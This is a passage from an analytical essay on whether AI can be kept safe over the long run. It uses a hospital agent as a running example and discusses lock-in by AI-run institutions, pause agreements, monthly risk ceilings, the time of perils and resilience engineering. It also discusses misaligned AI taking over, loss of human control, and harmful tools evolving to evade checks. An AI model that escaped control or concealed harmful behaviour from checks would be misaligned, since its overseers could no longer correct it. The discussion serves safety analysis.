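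Halting progress would prevent many unforeseen situations. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth partly because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But stagnation would mean giving up an enormous amount. A hospital that never changed its treatments, for example, would fail its patients by denying them better ones. Even a stagnant society would face new diseases and changes in the climate.

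Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats solid. They acknowledge that their case is weakest on drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They judge it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

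### What a locked-in institution would need

Lock-in means fixing a goal or institution so firmly that it persists for a very long time. The argument that this is feasible makes two large assumptions. The first is that someone has solved the alignment problem, at least well enough to build AI that reliably works for the institution. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be possible with enough time and effort, partly because the institution would need only AI of about human ability, and could use slow and expensive methods if it had no competitors. They also warn that misaligned AI could take over before anyone solves the problem.

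The second assumption is that there is a *dominant institution*, one that has uncontested economic and military power and wants to keep it. It could use loyal AI systems to run everything it depends on and to watch anyone who might threaten it. The paper estimates that even watching every person constantly would take only a small fraction of such a society's output. The hospital's board has no such power. It buys its agent from a company that has rivals and releases new models under commercial pressure, and nobody can expect the company to halt progress for the board's sake.

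A dominant institution would still have to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that these have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, the risk over a million years would be 63%. They expect an AI-run institution to do far better, because the main global danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks the sun for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until it cleared.

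None of this would make the institution safe, because error correction would protect any goal equally well, whether it is to preserve democracy, enforce one religion or keep a dictator's family in power. The paper says locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. It suggests a good institution might resist all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. Repeatedly resetting and testing the AI systems, as proposed, might also be cruel if they turn out to be sentient.

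Even a harmless goal, perfectly preserved, can lead to harm, as it did in the epidemic ward.

### Whether effects in the world can be corrected

Ellen's fellow defenders accept that error correction works very well on individual bits, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that it doesn't stop an AI from changing as it learns. The two sides disagree about whether any similarly powerful method can correct an AI's effects on the world.

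Error correction works on stored data because the other copies show the right value, accidents rarely hit most of the copies at once, and a repair restores the data completely. The hospital's list of accounts has all three advantages. If a disk fails, the agent can use another copy to restore every account.

Closing an account has different consequences. The hospital can't detect the mistake by comparing itself with a copy in which the accounts stayed open. The same mistaken assumption affects every ward where the agent works. If a patient dies because a nurse couldn't open a cabinet, a backup can't reverse the harm.

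Designers can make some effects in the world a little more like data, which is easy to repair. They could try a new policy at one hospital and compare the results with those at other hospitals, use models from different companies so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes, and suspend accounts before deleting them. Each measure covers only some effects, and people have to choose which ones.

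People have corrected at least one unforeseen effect on a planetary scale. Manufacturers adopted chemicals called CFCs as safe refrigerants in the 1930s. Decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. But the scientists and governments needed the ozone layer themselves, so the episode is little evidence of how machines that didn't need it would act, unless those machines still cared about people.

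Researchers could gather more evidence by measuring how the effort control takes grows. For calculations, engineers know that this overhead rises with the logarithm of the calculation's length. Nobody has a similar law for side effects, but researchers could look for one in a sealed simulation. They would let a large population of agents copy, modify and repair their own tools over thousands of generations, and watch for tools that spread at the expense of the agents' assigned goal. They would then repeat this with ten times as many agents. If the share of effort needed to keep such tools rare stayed about the same, that would count against the fifth premise. If it kept rising until the agents had no effort left for anything else, Ellen and Landry would have their first real experimental support.

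The researchers could also test Ellen's claim that checks lead to undetectable variants. They would plant many kinds of harmful tools without telling the agents that run the checks, and record what share the checks caught in early and late generations. If there were selection for concealment, that share would fall, unless the agents improved their checks fast enough to compensate.

A simulation contains only the kinds of side effect its programmers made possible, so somebody would also have to collect evidence from real use. A hospital group could record every unforeseen effect of its agents, how long staff took to discover it, and whether they fully reversed it. The fifth premise would look much less likely if staff discovered effects faster and irreversible effects became rarer while the agents took on more work.

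Better evidence might change some minds. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk from AI and looked for where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these points concerned causes, 26% forecasts and only 11% values. They describe the central question as whether AI is designed, with behaviour its makers can anticipate, or emerges and behaves in ways they can't foresee.

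## What can be done without a permanent guarantee

Neither side in the dispute about long-run control has proved its case, and the hospital's board still has to decide whether to buy the agent. Governments face the same kind of decision about far more dangerous systems. Suppose that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of such systems permanently. This doesn't settle what to do, since people fly in aircraft and live below dams without permanent guarantees. There are at least four positions:

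- *Don't build them.* Remmelt Ellen holds this view about self-sufficient machinery, because nobody can undo an extinction.
- *Build them only under a limit on risk.* The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may take per month.
- *Build them gradually and correct failures as they come.* Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe in the way that aircraft did.
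- *Get through a short dangerous period, after which the hazard falls.* Toby Ord, the philosopher who studied agents' hazard rates, thinks that humanity as a whole is living through such a period.

### Not building

An advantage of Ellen's position is that nobody has to estimate the odds. Roman Yampolskiy's argument about a perpetual safety machine supports it somewhat, but he concludes only that permanent safety can't be guaranteed, and someone still has to judge which risks are worth taking.

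A ban also has to bind everyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier AI between two rival countries. Both gain from the pause, but each could gain more by breaking it in secret, so it lasts only while each can detect a secret advance and respond in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which makes a secret advance quicker. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it started when the pause began, but less than six months if it started two years later. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months.

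These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who wants a long ban. One proposal for the United States and China calls for a five-year pause. A ban that also limited the supply of chips might last longer, because growing computing power shortens the time to respond.

### A ceiling on risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what it would take to develop AI under a monthly cap. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard per month is

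(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the *state hazard*, the hazard per month of using a model of the present capability. The *step hazard*, k, is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. S measures safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. At the hospital, h would be the danger of running the present agent for another month, and k the danger of upgrading it.

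Slowing down adds risk in this model because it lengthens the period of operation. Suppose a company plans ten upgrades, each with a step hazard of 1%, and every month of operation adds a state hazard of 0.2%. At one upgrade a month, the total hazard is 10% + 2% = 12%. At one every three months, the upgrades still add 10%, but thirty months of operation add 6%, for a total of 16%. The slower schedule is safer only if researchers use the extra time to cut that total by more than a quarter.

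Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, AI at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an assumption based on the group's judgement, and Gan cites much lower figures from others, including 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

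If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. If the company pauses development for a year at the start but continues safety research, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and after a year about 36% of H remains, or 0.493. The existing model stays in use during the pause and adds 0.018. The total is 0.511, which gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the 8.3% to produce the 40%, which is another of the group's judgements, so this result isn't evidence that a pause would work so well.

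A late pause does less good. A pause of this kind after about month 16 increases the risk, because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

The cap in Gan's example is a hazard of about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. No milestone may arrive more than a year late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months. This is possible in principle, since the company has 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep to both the cap and the deadline.

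Gan also describes a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then develops at the original pace. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At the 69% level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so nobody knows which case applies.

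A monthly cap is also a poor substitute for a limit on total risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the assumed risk at full speed. Gan's plan does much better only because it stays far below the cap most of the time. To keep the total below 5%, the hazard would have to average about 0.17% a month. Gan notes that regulators could limit the cumulative hazard directly.

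Applying a cap would still require knowing what the hazard is. By the rule of three, a company would need about 190 months without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that its risk is no more than 1.6% a month, and its models would change throughout that time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that if a rival keeps racing, a cap in the leading country alone can lower that country's own risk but raise the world's, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the rival catch up when systems are already very capable.

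Both papers count the hazard only until AI reaches the final level. The risk-ceiling paper suggests that a highly capable AI still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continues past the final level, total risk keeps growing.

### The time of perils

The hope that danger will be high for a while and then fall is much older than this model. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that begins when a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity entered such a period with nuclear weapons and that its power has since grown much faster than its wisdom. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes a passage that calls the situation "unsustainable"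 and says people will either bring the risk down within a few centuries or probably lose everything.

Ord calls the safe condition after a period of high risk *existential security*. According to *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this doesn't require zero risk, but the yearly risk has to keep falling or remain extremely low. If the yearly risk falls too slowly, however, catastrophe is still certain eventually. The post interprets Ord as meaning that the total risk across all time stays low, which is a stricter and better condition. It also suggests that the yearly risk might fall fast enough because there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent.

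In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) examines what this hope requires. He questions whether preventing existential catastrophe has the astronomical value that many people claim. In his simplest model, every century of human life has value v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of only four centuries if r is 20% and almost a thousand if r is 0.1%.

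Suppose people can halve the risk for this century only. If r is 20%, they gain a 10% chance of a future worth five centuries, counting this one. If r is 2%, they gain a 1% chance of a future worth fifty. Both gains are worth half a century. Halving a higher risk is no more valuable, because the shorter future that people can expect if they survive exactly offsets the greater danger now.

A time of perils changes the result because survivors get a long, safe future. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, and that people can cut this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for the person to try hard to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if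 it lasts a year, survival is practically hopeless and they would do better to enjoy the time left. So the argument requires a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting both are inadequate. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But complete unity would give the government of a country with 5% of the world's people at most twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad thinks this could not reduce risk nearly enough.

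Another hope is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they often do on clean air. Thorstad replies that the economic model behind this hope treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Settling other planets would not help quickly either. It would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century, and a colony on Mars would hardly stop an AI that had taken over the Earth.

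These objections show that the time of perils hypothesis needs better support, but they do not show that it is false. The most relevant reason to believe it here is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a note but says that the question is too large for his paper. Finnveden and colleagues' locked-in institution would be such an authority, though it could just as easily preserve a dictatorship. Thorstad's conclusion also concerns the value of the very long future, and he accepts that some safety work may be worth its cost for the people alive today.

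### Correcting failures as they come

LeCun expects AI to become safe as cars and aircraft did, through "a process of iterative refinement", rather than by getting past a single dangerous threshold. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. The history of aviation supports him up to a point. After two Comet jetliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed cabins. The people on board died, but the engineers could learn from the accidents and try again.

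Yann LeCun considers large language models intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. He would replace them with systems that pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compares the risk to that of flying, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He has also argued that language models are too weak to be a threat, which is harder to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face.

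According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from even a catastrophic failure. LeCun expects, for example, that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks spam, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

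The past countermeasures LeCun appeals to were built by people who survived to build them, so they can't show what happens after a failure that nobody survives. His approach is still sensible for the hospital, as long as the agent's early mistakes are small and someone notices them.

### Whether safety measures could make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that if a serious failure is bound to happen, preventing early failures may be a mistake. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her would be wrong.

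Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse things are expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised instruments don't become more dangerous every year. It counts against suspending hospital accounts before deleting them only if this precaution reassures the board so much that it puts the agent in charge of the infusion pumps.

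The argument depends most on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose AI would have its first serious failure in year three without safety work and in year six with it, and that the deaths from such a failure double every year. Safety work then makes the first failure eight times as deadly. But if it also reduces the chance of such a failure ever happening from 100% to below one in eight, it lowers the expected number of deaths. The argument therefore needs something close to the certain-harm claim. The no-bound claim isn't enough, because safety work may greatly reduce a risk even if nobody can put an upper bound on it.

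Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this much, for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, a problem they call *bottlenecking*. Safety also requires precision that destruction doesn't. And even if AI's power to protect keeps pace with its power to harm, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect imperfect safety, but they don't make failure certain. The gambler who holds 99 of the 100 chips has only a 1% chance of ruin, even though the gambler's holdings fluctuate too.

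Another reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to every new climb, but they admit they have no decisive answer to the view that a bad enough failure would end all climbing permanently. OpenAI's break-in led the company to pause some training and improve its monitoring. On their argument, the pause was a benefit of failing early, but the better monitoring may act like a climber's chalk, preventing small failures now and making a later one worse.

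The second premise also has a limit. Once the climber is high enough that a fall would kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse, and chalk gives her more time alive. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that a powerful enough AI could do worse things than kill everyone.

Their comparison also leaves out the most obvious option, telling the climber to come down. Someone who believed all four premises would have more reason to stop the development of powerful AI than to let it continue without safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues do list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the possible consequences.

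### Preparing for surprises

They also concede that fixing handles to the cliff might be a good idea, because handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Researchers in *resilience engineering* look for such measures. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and other safety researchers founded the field in the early 2000s, drawing on studies of places such as hospitals and control rooms. In traditional safety work, people list the ways a system can fail and try to block each one. Hollnagel and Woods assume that the list will always be incomplete, and ask how an organisation can cope with what isn't on it. A brittle system works well within the limits its designers planned for, but collapses when a surprise pushes it beyond them. Woods calls a system's ability to stretch in that situation *graceful extensibility*.

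For the epidemic ward, *spare capacity* could be a second medicine cabinet that opens with an ordinary key. It would help whether the failure came from the agent, a power cut or something nobody had thought of. But spare capacity looks like waste when nothing goes wrong. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, Woods argued that pressure for speed and savings had gradually reduced NASA's safety margins without its managers noticing. A hospital that buys an agent to save money will face the same pressure to dismiss the staff who could take over from it.

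*Early detection* means noticing trouble while it is still small, for example with an alarm on refused logins. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* recommends that researchers give up on complete control of superintelligent AI and put their resources into detecting and limiting departures from expected behaviour. Haider bases this on theorems such as Turing's and Gödel's, which don't rule out safety for a particular system. The advice is still sound, because even a system proven safe can meet a situation the proof didn't cover.

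*Reversible actions* include suspending accounts instead of deleting them. *Practised recovery* means rehearsing what to do when something breaks. Netflix, for example, built a program that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours, so that its engineers have to design services that keep running. The hospital could switch the agent off for an hour every month and have the staff do its work by hand, to find out which tasks nobody remembers how to do.

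These measures depend to different degrees on failures being survivable. Practised recovery and spare capacity help only if people survive and still have equipment that the failure hasn't reached. Early detection can work against a disaster that nobody would survive, but only if the disaster first gives a warning that people survive and recognise in time. Reversible actions make a failure survivable because people can undo them. But people can't take back a fatal dose of medicine, or return to an earlier AI model after losing control of the computers that run it.
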